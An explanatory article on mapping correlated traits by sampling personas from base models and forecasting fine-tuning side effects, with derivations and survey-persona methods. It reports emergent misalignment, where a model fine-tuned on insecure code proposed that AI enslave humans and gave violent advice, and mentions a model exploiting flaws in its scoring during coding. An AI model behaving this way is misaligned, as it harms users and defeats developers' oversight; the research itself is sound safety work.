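# Mapping correlated traits by sampling personas from base models, and predicting the side effects of fine-tuning

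## Base models, personas and the idea of a trait map

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Most people use these programs as assistants, such as ChatGPT or Claude, and each assistant has a fairly steady manner: polite, helpful, reluctant to do harm. The base model is an earlier version of the same program and has no single manner. It will continue a sermon or a ransom note, depending on which opening it is given. Because a base model can write as so many characters, researchers can study it much as a psychologist studies a population. They draw many characters from it, score each one on traits such as honesty, spite and caution, and work out which traits tend to occur together. The result is a trait map, a table of how strongly each trait goes with each other trait.

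The interest in such maps is partly practical. Developers often train a finished model a little further to change one thing about it, and sometimes other things change too. In the best-known case, researchers trained a model to write faulty computer code, and it also began to talk about enslaving humans. If traits come in bundles that already exist in the base model, a map of those bundles might let developers predict such side effects.

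### Why predicting text involves modelling people

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of token i given all the tokens before it is written p(x_i | x_1 … x_{i−1}). In pre-training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights, the numbers it uses to calculate these probabilities, so that the actual next token at each position becomes slightly more probable. The result is a base model, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. To generate text, one draws a token from the predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

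People wrote most of the training text, and what a person writes next depends on what that person believes and wants. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives the example of a document that is about to present the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone believes this, so the model cannot get far by reproducing similar sentences. To continue the document plausibly, it has to estimate what else someone who believes this would be likely to believe. One belief is evidence about others, so a model that uses this evidence predicts text better than one that does not.

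Andreas also tested the idea with a miniature encyclopedia written by three types of author. A-types believe one set of propositions, B-types believe a different set, and O-types believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each, every article having one unlabelled author, and trained a small network to predict them. Although the encyclopedia as a whole contradicted itself, the network's own articles followed individual authors. Of these articles, 31% fitted an A-type, 33% a B-type, and 36% only an O-type. A simple linear classifier recovered the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal numbers halfway through an article. When Andreas started the network in the average internal state of A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. This is an early and very small example of steering,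 which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal numbers while it writes.

Real text has no such tidy author types, and real models follow their authors less reliably. In one of Andreas's samples, from a version of GPT-3, the narrator says they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, but also that she always made it for them in childhood. Newer base models do much better. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at the AI company Anthropic, give an example in *The Persona Selection Model* from the base model of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the prompt, Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. In the model's continuation, David gives her a lukewarm reference, which hurts her chances. To write this, the model has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know.

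Marks and colleagues call the characters that a model can simulate in this way *personas*. A persona may be a real person, a fictional one or an AI system from a film. In a trait map, a persona is a bundle of *traits*, which are lasting tendencies to behave in some way, such as honesty or spite. (Researchers also call these "propensities" or "dispositions".) One cruel remark does not make a character cruel, so scoring a trait requires looking at behaviour across many situations.

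The persona is also distinct from the model that produces it. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) illustrates the difference with the game of twenty questions. A human player picks an object and sticks to it, but a language model can play without ever settling on one. It produces answers consistent with its earlier answers, and each one narrows the range of objects that would still fit. The paper argues that the same is true of character. Many characters are possible at the start of a text, and each further sentence rules some out. Continuing the same opening a thousand times may therefore produce a thousand different characters, which makes it possible to sample them as a population.

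### From base model to assistant

A base model is awkward to use as an assistant. Given a question, it may add more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, base models "treat instructions as text to complete rather than commands to execute". One remedy that needs no training is to put the user's request in a document laid out as a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant, perhaps after some sample conversations. The model then continues the assistant's part.

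Developers also change the weights, in a phase called post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. Reinforcement learning often follows. The model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and the developers adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from a second model trained on human rankings, or from an automatic check of whether a task succeeded.

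Post-training typically uses far less text than pre-training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in pre-training and 45 billion in post-training, a ratio of about 130 to 1. This ratio alone doesn't establish that an assistant's character comes mostly from the base model, because a short phase of training can change behaviour a great deal.

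The phases of training have also become less distinct. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest was pre-trained on 15.1 trillion tokens and then "mid-trained" on about 1.9 trillion more, with the same prediction task but more carefully chosen text. About 10 trillion tokens of the pre-training corpus are synthetic (generated by software), and the mid-training text includes records of AI agents at work, already in chat format. Some of the characters in a recent base model are therefore probably earlier AI assistants rather than people from human writing, and a trait map of such a model will include them.

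*Fine-tuning*, in the broad sense, is any further training of a model on a chosen, usually small dataset. A company might fine-tune an assistant on its own support conversations or on examples of good legal drafting. Because the model uses the same weights for every topic, this training can also change its behavior on topics outside the examples.

### The insecure-code result

Jan Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated ones. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks whose answers contained security vulnerabilities. *Nature* published the work in January 2026, and Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the main figures. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code over 80% of the time, as intended, while the original rarely did. But on a set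 of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, against 0% for the original. Some answers proposed that AI should enslave humans, and others contained violent advice. Betley and colleagues named the effect *emergent misalignment*.

Two comparisons narrow down the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear when the team trained on secure code, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to produce it. The effect also did not appear when the code was insecure but the request presented it as educational material. This second result is more puzzling, because the model learned to produce much the same kind of code without its character changing.

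Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the 20% figure comes from eight questions that the original team picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On the 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein then repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and twelve open models. They trained one version of each model on secure code and another on insecure code, and compared how the two completed 240 unfinished sentences. One of these began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The secure-code version of a large DeepSeek model wrote about ending the friendship, while the insecure-code version wrote about tracking the person down with a gun and making them beg for their life.

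The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but only two of the twelve open models showed it in both training runs, and those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters. Betley's team had reported it in a model with 32 billion, so size probably doesn't fully explain the difference. Emergent misalignment is real but inconsistent across models, and a good theory of side effects would have to explain why it appears in some and not others.

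### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues offer an explanation, which they call the persona selection model, for why fine-tuning a model on bad code also makes it hostile. On their account, pre-training teaches a model to simulate many personas, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, with which users then mostly interact. They credit the idea to Andreas, Shanahan and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues (2023), Byrnes (2024), and two pseudonymous writers, janus (2022) and nostalgebraist (2025).

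The formal statement of *the persona selection model* borrows from probability theory. After pre-training, the model holds a distribution over personas, including many rival hypotheses about what the Assistant is like: helpful, rude, manipulative. Each training example, an input x with an output y, then acts as evidence. Hypotheses under which the Assistant would answer x with y gain weight, and those under which it would not lose weight. This is Bayes' rule:

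P(persona | x, y) ∝ P(persona) × P(y | x, persona)

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this can work. Suppose the model starts with 98% of its weight on an honest programmer and 2% on a malicious one. The honest programmer would slip an unrequested vulnerability into 1% of answers, and the malicious one into 50%. After one insecure example, the two hypotheses are about level, since 0.98 × 0.01 is close to 0.02 × 0.50. After a second, the malicious programmer has about 98% of the weight. This character's traits also affect answers unrelated to code, so when a user asks about the future of humanity, the answer comes from the same bundle of traits that explained the vulnerabilities. Real training adjusts the model's parameters step by step and does not run this calculation, so the rule is best taken as a description of where training tends to end up.

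The account also fits the educational comparison. A programmer who writes insecure code for a class that asked for it shows no sign of malice, so those examples don't make the malicious hypothesis more likely. The mechanism also applies to traits unrelated to malice. Marks and colleagues cite a model that learned to use archaic bird names and then answered questions on other subjects as if it were living in the 19th century. For instance, it said that the United States had 38 states.

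They note that post-training can teach abilities that no earlier persona had, and that the Assistant need not be the same character from one conversation to the next. They also leave open whether the persona explains all of an assistant's behaviour. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter version for general readers, adds the concern that longer and more intensive post-training may make future models less persona-like. If the account is even roughly right, the side effects of a fine-tune depend on which traits go together in the model's stock of personas, and researchers can try to measure that before fine-tuning.

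### From bundles of traits to a map

The proposal to map correlated traits by sampling personas from base models comes largely from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works on what it calls s-risks, outcomes in which powerful AI causes suffering on an astronomical scale. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* singles out spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness because an AI system with such traits might cause suffering deliberately. The organisation wants to know how these traits arise.

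Warncke, Riché and Tan (2025), in *A Case for Model Persona Research*, define personas loosely as "collections of correlated propensities". This definition emphasises statistics, whereas Marks and colleagues emphasise characters in a story. On this view, traits that occur together in the pre-training text form bundles in the model, and training the model on some traits in a bundle pushes it towards the rest. If so, researchers could use methods from psychology to study the bundles, even those that match no familiar human type.

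*A Case for Model Persona Research* also lists ways the idea could fail. Enough optimisation might instil certain propensities in any model because they are useful for almost any goal, and the persona would then make little difference. Advanced systems might have characters too alien for human intuition, and the notion of a persona may turn out to be imprecise. The paper adds that its picture of the assistant as a recombination of existing personas probably suits training on instructions better than reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. This reservation is significant because developers now rely heavily on that kind of reinforcement learning.

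Two months later, the same three researchers published *Concrete Research Ideas on AI Personas* (Warncke, Riché and Tan, 2026), a list of projects. They asked which traits naturally correlate under fine-tuning, and whether one could find "the big 5" for language models. In human psychology, the Big Five are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists found these by collecting ratings of many people on many traits and looking for a few underlying dimensions that would account for most of the correlations. A comparable set for language models would summarize a large trait map in a few numbers, though its dimensions might be nothing like the human five.

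A base model picks up patterns from examples in its prompt with no change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. If the prompt contains several answers by a spiteful character, the model will continue in that character, probably with other traits that such characters tend to have. *Concrete research ideas on AI personas* also proposes, as a hypothesis that one can test fairly directly, that fine-tuning generalises in a similar way. What a base model does after reading some examples would then predict what a model derived from it will do after training on them. The three researchers believe that this mechanism lies behind many of the surprising results, and they mention encouraging early work by Tan on toy models. They also warn that they had not subjected most of the ideas on their list to serious criticism.

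If the hypothesis holds, a developer who plans to train a model to be more cooperative could first look up cooperation in the map, see which traits go with it, and test for those before release. But the map records which traits occur together across many characters, which doesn't guarantee that training on one trait will change the others, so a map made before training may not show which side effects to expect. By October 2026, *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026, with Warncke as mentor) had directly tested whether anyone can forecast such changes.

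## What it means for two traits to go together

Researchers call two traits correlated when they tend to occur together across personas, when training on one changes the other, when prompting for one changes the other, or when the network represents them similarly. These four measurements often give different results. Under certain assumptions, though, a short derivation shows that the co-occurrence of traits determines what training will do.

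### Four kinds of correlation

To measure *co-occurrence*, a researcher samples many personas and scores each persona p on two traits. Write a(p) for its score on trait A and b(p) for its score on trait B. The covariance of the traits is

Cov(A, B) = E[ab] − E[a] E[b]

where E means the average over personas. It is positive when personas that score high on A also tend to score high on B. Dividing it by the standard deviations of A and B gives the familiar correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. None of this requires A to cause B. *Alignment Fine-tuning is Character Writing*, an essay on how models acquire personalities, points out that a person's political views give some clue as to whether they prefer Starbucks or Dunkin' Donuts. Nobody would expect to change a person's vote by changing their coffee.

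*Prompted spillover* is the change in B when a researcher prompts the model to show A. If the prompt acted only as evidence about who is speaking, this change would follow from co-occurrence, because the model would write as one of the personas that have A, and B would take its average value among them. The essay's author saw something like this when a model, asked to play a half-French character from a 300-word description, brought up wine and cheese in its first reply. But a model trained to follow instructions can also treat a request for bluntness as only an instruction, not as evidence about who is speaking.

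*Trained spillover* is the change in B after fine-tuning on A, and prompting with examples of A does not reliably predict it. Hunter and colleagues put eight examples of a trait in the prompt, separately fine-tuned on 50 examples of the same trait, and compared the side effects across 24 traits. The two sets of side effects had a Spearman rank correlation (where 1 means identical rankings) of 0.67 in a base model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, and 0.16 in the assistant version of the same model. Part of this gap may reflect weaker prompting, because the prompted examples failed to shift their own trait for six traits in the assistant and two in the base model. Early experiments by Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, suggest another possible reason, which is that a model usually role-plays a persona it picks up from a prompt but takes on a persona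 more fully when it learns it through fine-tuning.

B can also change in training for reasons unrelated to A. Hunter and colleagues found that fine-tuning the assistant Qwen3.5-9B on almost any trait tended to lower its concern for the user, by 0.99 on their standardised scale. Training on neutral examples, chosen to show no particular trait, lowered it by 0.34. They call this general movement drift. A fall in concern for the user after training on risk-taking, for example, is therefore weak evidence that the two traits are linked, unless it is larger than the fall after training on other things.

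The remaining measurement, *directional similarity*, compares two traits using a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. For each trait, a researcher averages the activations over answers that show the trait and over answers that don't, then subtracts the second average from the first. The result is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. The cosine similarity of the two traits' vectors, u and v, is u·v / (|u||v|). It equals 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

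Traits can have similar effects on a model's behaviour without having similar vectors. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), researchers added vectors to models' activations to reduce sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Vectors for critical roles achieved 68–98% of the effect of a vector made specifically for sycophancy, yet were almost at right angles to it, with cosines below 0.17 in absolute value. This is a good reason to distinguish the cosine of two behaviours from the measured effect of one on the other, as *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) does. That paper treats it as an open question whether traits with similar vectors will change together.

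Traits that are opposites in behaviour can also shift a model's activations in similar directions. In an earlier version of their experiment, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on each of 24 traits and recorded how its activations shifted on neutral prompts. All 276 pairs of shifts had positive cosines, including the pairs for opposite traits. Much of this similarity came from a component common to every fine-tune. After the team removed that component, the shifts for opposite traits still pointed apart no more than those for random pairs of traits.

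Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, made the comparison on a larger scale. They steered three models towards about 50 behaviours each and scored the effect on 67. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of five alternative similarity measures reached 23%. Behaviours also co-occurred differently under steering than in ordinary text. Under steering, a single pattern, roughly long and elaborate answers against short ones, explained about 64% of the variation, while the largest pattern in ordinary text from the same models explained only 8.6–10%. Steering evidently tied together behaviours that were only loosely connected before.

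### From co-occurrence to a forecast

For a trait map to predict trained spillover, there has to be some account of what training does to the personas. The simplest account is that it leaves each persona as it was and changes only how much weight the model gives it. Let w(p) be the weight of persona p before training, with all the weights adding up to 1. Suppose that training on trait A multiplies each weight by e^{η a(p)}, where η (eta) measures how hard the training pushes. The new weights are

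w_η(p) = w(p) e^{η a(p)} / Z(η), where Z(η) = Σ w(p) e^{η a(p)}

and Z simply rescales them so that they again add up to 1. The average of B after training is then

E_η[b] = Σ w(p) b(p) e^{η a(p)} / Z(η)

To find how fast this changes, differentiate with respect to η. Differentiating the numerator brings down a factor of a(p), which gives the average of ab. Differentiating the denominator subtracts the product of the two averages. The result is

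dE_η[b] / dη = E_η[ab] − E_η[a] E_η[b] = Cov_η(A, B)

Before training η is 0, so the initial rate of change of B is the covariance of A and B among the original personas, which is what a trait map contains. The same calculation with A in place of B shows that A itself changes at the rate Var(A), its variance. Dividing one rate by the other gives

change in B per unit change in A ≈ Cov(A, B) / Var(A)

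This is the slope of the ordinary regression line of B on A. If a developer plotted each sampled persona as a point, with A along the bottom and B up the side, the best-fitting straight line through the points would give the forecast.

Other fields have long used this result. In evolutionary biology, organisms take the place of personas, and the multiplying factor is fitness, the number of offspring each type leaves. *Natural selection. VI. Partitioning the information in fitness and characters* (2013) gives the change in an average trait z under selection as Cov(w, z) / w̄, where w is fitness and w̄ its average. This version is exact for a push of any strength, and fitness need not take the exponential form. Breeders also deal with selection on several traits at once. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection*, a study of the plant *Brassica rapa*,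 computed the indirect change in each trait by taking its genetic covariance with each other trait, multiplying by the strength of selection on that other trait, and adding up the results. A forecast for fine-tuning would probably need the same sum, since few sets of training examples exhibit only one trait.

Covariances have also guided a real training run in machine learning. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) started with a reward model (a model that scores answers) that had learned to favour long, heavily formatted answers. For each training example, they used a covariance to estimate how giving it more weight would change the model's errors, and then they retrained the model on reweighted data. Accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on questions where the plainer answer was right and fell by 14.0 points where the more elaborate answer was right, both in the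 intended direction. However, their population consisted of slightly different versions of the network's weights, so the result supports the mathematics but does not show that personas behave this way.

### Why an exponential?

The factor e^{η a(p)} is best justified by reinforcement learning. Developers often reward a model for good answers while penalising it for moving too far from its starting point. They measure this distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, proves that the best compromise multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^{reward/β}, where β is the strength of the penalty. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) also proves this, and shows that no other distribution does as well.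 If the reward is the score on trait A, η is 1/β.

This justification has a gap because the proof is about answers, and one persona can give many different answers. Rewarding honest answers gives more weight to honest personas, but it also makes every persona more likely to answer honestly. The proof also describes the end point of ideal training, and real training may stop well short of that.

For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the argument starts from Bayes' rule: each example multiplies a persona's weight by the probability that the persona would have written it. The exponential form follows if the logarithm of that probability rises linearly with a(p). This is a demanding condition, because it means that only how much of trait A the examples show can matter. Marks and colleagues also consider the general view of fine-tuning as conditioning, which *the persona selection model* draws on,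 somewhat too strong for the evidence.

Reweighting occurs in at least one setting built to produce it. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* used SFT to give a model a mixture of policies, or ways of responding, and then applied reinforcement learning. The policies that earned the most reward displaced the others. In one case, the same questions appeared with two formatting tags, and training on questions with one tag reduced performance on questions with the other to zero. The side effect came entirely from which behaviours happened to go together in the mixture.

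### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model can write as four types of programmer. Trait A is writing insecure code and trait B is hostility, both scored from 0 to 1. The likelihood column is the probability that each type would write a particular set of training examples.

| Persona | Share before | Insecure code | Hostility | Likelihood of examples | Share after |
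|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful professionals | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Novices | 30% | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 32% |
| Jokers | 15% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 41% |
| Saboteurs | 5% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 27% |

Before training, average hostility is 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.125. Half of the personas write insecure code, and their average hostility is 0.125 / 0.5 = 0.25. The regression formula gives the same answer. The covariance is 0.125 − 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.0625 and the variance of insecure code is 0.25, so the slope is 0.25. If training raises insecure code from 0.5 to 1, a developer with this map would therefore expect average hostility to rise by 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, doubling to 0.25.

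The training examples might be more informative than the label "insecure code". For example, they might contain carefully hidden back doors, which a saboteur would write every time but a novice seldom would, despite leaving plenty of other holes in a program. Multiplying each share by its likelihood gives 0, 0.06, 0.075 and 0.05, which add up to 0.185. Average hostility is now (0.075 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 1) / 0.185, or about 0.47, nearly twice the forecast. A second, independent set of examples with the same likelihoods would raise it to 0.69, and further sets would push it towards 1 as saboteurs gained more weight in the average. The forecast from the map can never exceed 0.25, because it treats everyone who writes insecure code as equally likely to have written the examples.

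Now suppose the prompt asks for insecure code and all four types are equally likely to comply. The likelihoods are then equal and cancel out, so the shares don't change and hostility stays at 0.125. This matches what Betley's team found when the code was requested as educational material. Developers use the same effect in a technique called inoculation prompting.

In the biologists' exact formula, the change in hostility is Cov(L, b) / E[L], where L is the likelihood of the examples under each persona and b is the persona's hostility. A forecast from a trait map uses the trait score a in place of L. This works if the examples are typical of everyone who has the trait and goes wrong otherwise, so a developer who knows only the name of the trait has less information than one who has read the data.

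### What else the forecast assumes

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) found that fine-tuning can alter the personas themselves, whereas reweighting assumes that it only promotes or demotes them. Costa and Vicente had models play 100 personas and answer 30 questions about morality ten times each, before and after fine-tuning. In GPT-4o, the share of answers at the ends of the scale rose from 19% to 73% after training on insecure code and to 48% after training on secure code. Across four families of models, their measure of how consistently a persona repeated its answers fell by an average of 75% after insecure code and 60% after secure code. Costa and Vicente think that reweighting may happen at the same time. If so, the change in B has two parts, one from the personas' new weights and one from changes in their scores, and a map made before fine-tuning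 contains information only about the first.

The calculation also assumes that one set of weights applies everywhere, so that whichever persona training favours in coding also answers questions about ethics. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay that also treats training as selection, doesn't assume this. It describes selection among "cognitive patterns", which can be much narrower than a whole character, and cites a model that exploited flaws in its scoring when coding but behaved well in chat. The essay also points out that reinforcement learning can't reward behaviour the model never tries. A persona with a tiny weight may never appear during training, and so never be rewarded, however well it would have scored.

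Finally, the training method should matter only through how strongly it pushes the model. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, tested something close to this by fine-tuning five models on bad advice in one field and measuring how far the bad advice spread to others. After a standard transformation of the percentages, the results from different models and settings fell close to a single line. When models were trained on medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself advice, the line accounted for 97% of the variation. One would expect this regularity if the models had learned similar populations of personas from similar text.

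But the slope of the line depended on which layers they trained. With the same examples, updating only the first three layers gave a slope of 0.63, and updating only the last three gave 0.37. (For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference.) These experiments followed one trait across subjects rather than two different traits, but they are still a problem for any theory in which the personas and the examples alone determine the size of a side effect.

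### A correlation belongs to a population

In the invented example, the link between insecure code and hostility depends on the careful professionals. Without them, the population is 60% novices, 30% jokers and 10% saboteurs, all of whom write insecure code. Because that trait no longer varies, its covariance with hostility is zero and the map shows no connection. Yet training on the hidden back doors would still raise average hostility from 0.25 to 0.47, because saboteurs are more likely than novices to write such examples.

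Changing one group can even reverse the sign of the covariance. Suppose the careful half of the population are abrasive experts, with a hostility of 0.5 instead of 0. Average hostility is then 0.375, and the covariance becomes 0.125 − 0.5 × 0.375 = −0.0625. Training on insecure code should now make the model less hostile, even though the novices, jokers and saboteurs haven't changed.

A trait map therefore needs a description of the personas behind it, and the choice of personas can distort the map. Short persona descriptions are one likely cause. *Alignment Fine-tuning is Character Writing* argues that a base model falls back on crude stereotypes when it knows little about a character. In its example, a half-French character responded much more flexibly when the model was given the full text of a story instead of 300 words. If this is typical, personas sampled from one-line descriptions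 will have more strongly correlated traits than personas sampled from long documents.

The choice between sampling from a base model and sampling from an assistant matters even more. Post-training concentrates the model's probability on a narrow range of personas. If only one persona remained, its traits would not vary, so every covariance would be zero and reweighting would predict no side effects from fine-tuning. A map of the base model avoids this problem, but it describes a different population from the one a developer starts with when fine-tuning an assistant.

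### The prediction of symmetry

The regression slope depends on which trait the developer trains. In the original four-persona example, hostility rises by 0.25 for each unit of insecure code, whereas insecure code rises by 0.87 for each unit of hostility. The difference arises only because hostility varies less across the personas. If one measures each trait in its own standard deviations, both slopes become

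r = Cov(A, B) / (σ_A σ_B)

where σ is the standard deviation. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient, and it is the same in both directions. In the example it is 0.47 (the match with the hostility figure is a coincidence). Simple reweighting thus predicts that if training on A raises B by half a standard deviation for each one that A gains, training on B will do the same to A.

The prediction is exact only for small pushes. In the example, raising hostility all the way to 1 leaves only saboteurs, and insecure code then gains 0.31 standard deviations for each standard deviation hostility gains. For small pushes, the two effects must at least have the same sign, because both take the sign of the covariance.

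Steering often breaks this rule. Ong and colleagues looked at pairs of behaviours where steering had a clear effect in both directions, and found that the two effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of them. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A measure of similarity between two vectors has the same value in either order, so it could not have predicted both effects. Because steering is not training, this doesn't refute the reweighting account. However, Hunter and colleagues did train the traits, and found little symmetry after SFT (a correlation of 0.18) and more after reinforcement learning (0.56). Drift alone could produce some of that asymmetry, since it moves certain traits whatever the training data contain, so a fair test of reweighting would subtract drift first.

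## Drawing many personas from a base model

A trait map depends on which personas go into it, so the researcher first needs a suitable population. Because a base model doesn't follow requests, the researcher writes the beginning of a document that some character could plausibly have written, and samples many continuations. The beginning can specify almost nothing about the character or describe a complete personality. The more it specifies, the more the map reflects the researcher's choices rather than what the model learned.

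### Ways to begin the document

The least constrained method is to give the model a first-person phrase such as "I have always", or no prompt at all, and let it continue. In principle this samples characters about as often as their writing appears in the training text, so it should over-produce people who write a lot online. But much of the text on the web has no discernible author. Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) counted phrases in 4.9 billion tokens of C4, a public collection of web pages, for *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*. They found that many of the most common phrases were meaningless or came from notices about cookies, logging out and copyright. Sampling this way would therefore produce many texts with no character to score. The rest would be hard to compare, since one might be a film review and the next a complaint to a landlord.

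An open interview question, such as "Tell me about yourself", removes most of this clutter. It sets the genre as a person recounting their life, but leaves the person's age, job, beliefs and temperament to the model. The question probably favours reflective people who are used to talking about themselves, and it misses anyone who would never sit for an interview.

A prompt can imply a character through example answers, without describing it. *The persona selection model* cites a prompt by Askell and colleagues (2021) containing fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant. The examples specify only the behaviour they show, and the model fills in the character's other traits, so this method resembles fine-tuning more than the other methods do. Its variety is limited because the sample contains only the kinds of character for which somebody has supplied a transcript.

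Explicit descriptions give the researcher much more control. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) set each of the six traits in HEXACO, a standard personality model, to high, low or unspecified, which allows 729 combinations. It then compared the correlations among the resulting trait scores with those of 25,914 human respondents. This approach can produce combinations that are rare in ordinary text, but it gives them as much weight as common ones. *Setoka* (2026), which generates fictional users for testing personalised software, warns that choosing each trait independently may distort how traits occur together. It therefore draws all the scores jointly, using correlations from studies of people. This suits inventing believable users, but a trait map built this way would be circular, because the researcher would be recovering the human correlations they had put in. Specifying one trait and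 measuring the others would be more informative.

Models also don't always turn a description into the intended character. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), model-written personas kept their source's extraversion and neuroticism fairly well. Psychoticism, a trait that involves hostility and coldness, should correlate negatively with agreeableness, but the correlation was weak, and in one small model it was positive. The psychoticism scale has known reliability problems, which may explain part of this. Adding more detail to descriptions may not help much. Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, simulated people playing economic games and found that profiles with one well-chosen feature predicted human results about as well as fuller profiles. They also cite evidence that demographic descriptions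 can exaggerate the differences between groups and shrink those within them. Either effect would distort a trait map, because people in the same group would seem more alike than they are.

The remaining method uses a list of roles, such as judge, pirate or ghost. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used one list of roles and another of 240 traits. Each role specifies an archetype, and the model fills in the traits from its associations. This makes it easy to include villains and machines, but a single word gives the model little information beyond the stereotype. The list also gives every role equal weight, however rarely it appears in text.

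### How the life-story method works

Researchers have developed the interview approach furthest for a different purpose, imitating survey respondents. *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, called Anthology, which has four steps.

The team first generated about 10,000 stories by giving davinci-002, a base model from OpenAI, a short prompt asking the narrator's age, where they grew up, which events shaped them and what they care about. They kept the wording plain because academic language tends to produce educated narrators. They sampled at a temperature of 1, which means drawing each token with the probability that the model assigns to it. One narrator, in their sixties, recalls childhood breakfasts of Kool-Aid mixed with powdered milk, and a mother who spent the last of the money on roses. These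 details, which nobody specified, convey a good deal about the narrator's temperament as well as their income.

Next, the team labelled each story with the narrator's demographics. If the story stated an age, income or level of education, GPT-4o extracted it. Otherwise the team added a multiple-choice question after the story and sampled 40 answers from Llama 3. For example, if 30 of the 40 answers gave an age between 30 and 49, the persona would have a 75% probability of being in that group. Labelling with a distribution preserves the uncertainty when the text doesn't state the narrator's age. The same procedure would work for traits, for example by counting how often a persona lies in 40 situations.

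The third step matches the stories to real people. For a survey respondent i with characteristics t_i1 … t_ik (age, sex, income and so on), and a persona j, the score of a match is

w(i, j) = P_j(t_i1) × P_j(t_i2) × … × P_j(t_ik)

where P_j is the persona's distribution from the labelling step. "Greedy" matching gives each respondent the highest-scoring persona, even if another respondent already has it. The alternative allows each persona only once and maximises the total score. The team then added the respondent's actual demographics to the matched story, so the stories alone don't account for all of the fit.

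Finally, the model answers the survey with the story in its context. The earlier questions and answers stay in the context too, which helps keep the persona consistent.

Kang and colleagues replaced the single prompt with ten questions from the American Voices Project, an oral-history study. The questions start with the narrator's life story and then cover turning points, friends, neighbourhood, daily routine, politics, race, health, vaccination and mental health. The model writes each answer with all the earlier ones in its context. A second model checks each answer for contradictions and stray text, and if it finds any, the software samples a new answer. The team generated about 40,000 stories, averaging about 2,500 tokens each, from three base models with 24 to 70 billion parameters.

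*Anamnesis* (Yu, Suh and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source web platform that now makes 34,907 of the stories available to people who don't write code. A user can rank personas by how well they fit a group, or request equal numbers from several groups, though the second option is limited to 50 personas. A user can also define a new category, such as marital status, and have a model estimate it for every story. This last feature is probably the most useful for a trait map, because the category could be a disposition.

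### How closely the personas resemble people

Yu and colleagues tested the platform on three surveys from the Pew Research Center, using Llama-3.1-8B to answer. They matched the personas to human respondents and used two measures of error. The Wasserstein distance measures how much probability must move, and how far, to turn the distribution of the personas' answers to a question into the human one. For the correlation error, they subtracted the human table of correlations between questions from the personas' table, squared each cell, added up the squares and took the square root. In the following table, "description" is the better of two short demographic prompts, the story results use greedy matching, and the last column compares random halves of the human sample.

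| Survey topic and measure | Description | Life stories | Human halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and medicine: answers | 0.235 | 0.147 | 0.057 |
| Food and medicine: correlations | 1.481 | 0.964 | 0.418 |
| Politics: answers | 0.346 | 0.218 | 0.091 |
| Politics: correlations | 1.719 | 1.414 | 0.411 |
| AI and human enhancement: answers | 0.180 | 0.139 | 0.081 |
| AI and human enhancement: correlations | 1.229 | 1.352 | 0.327 |

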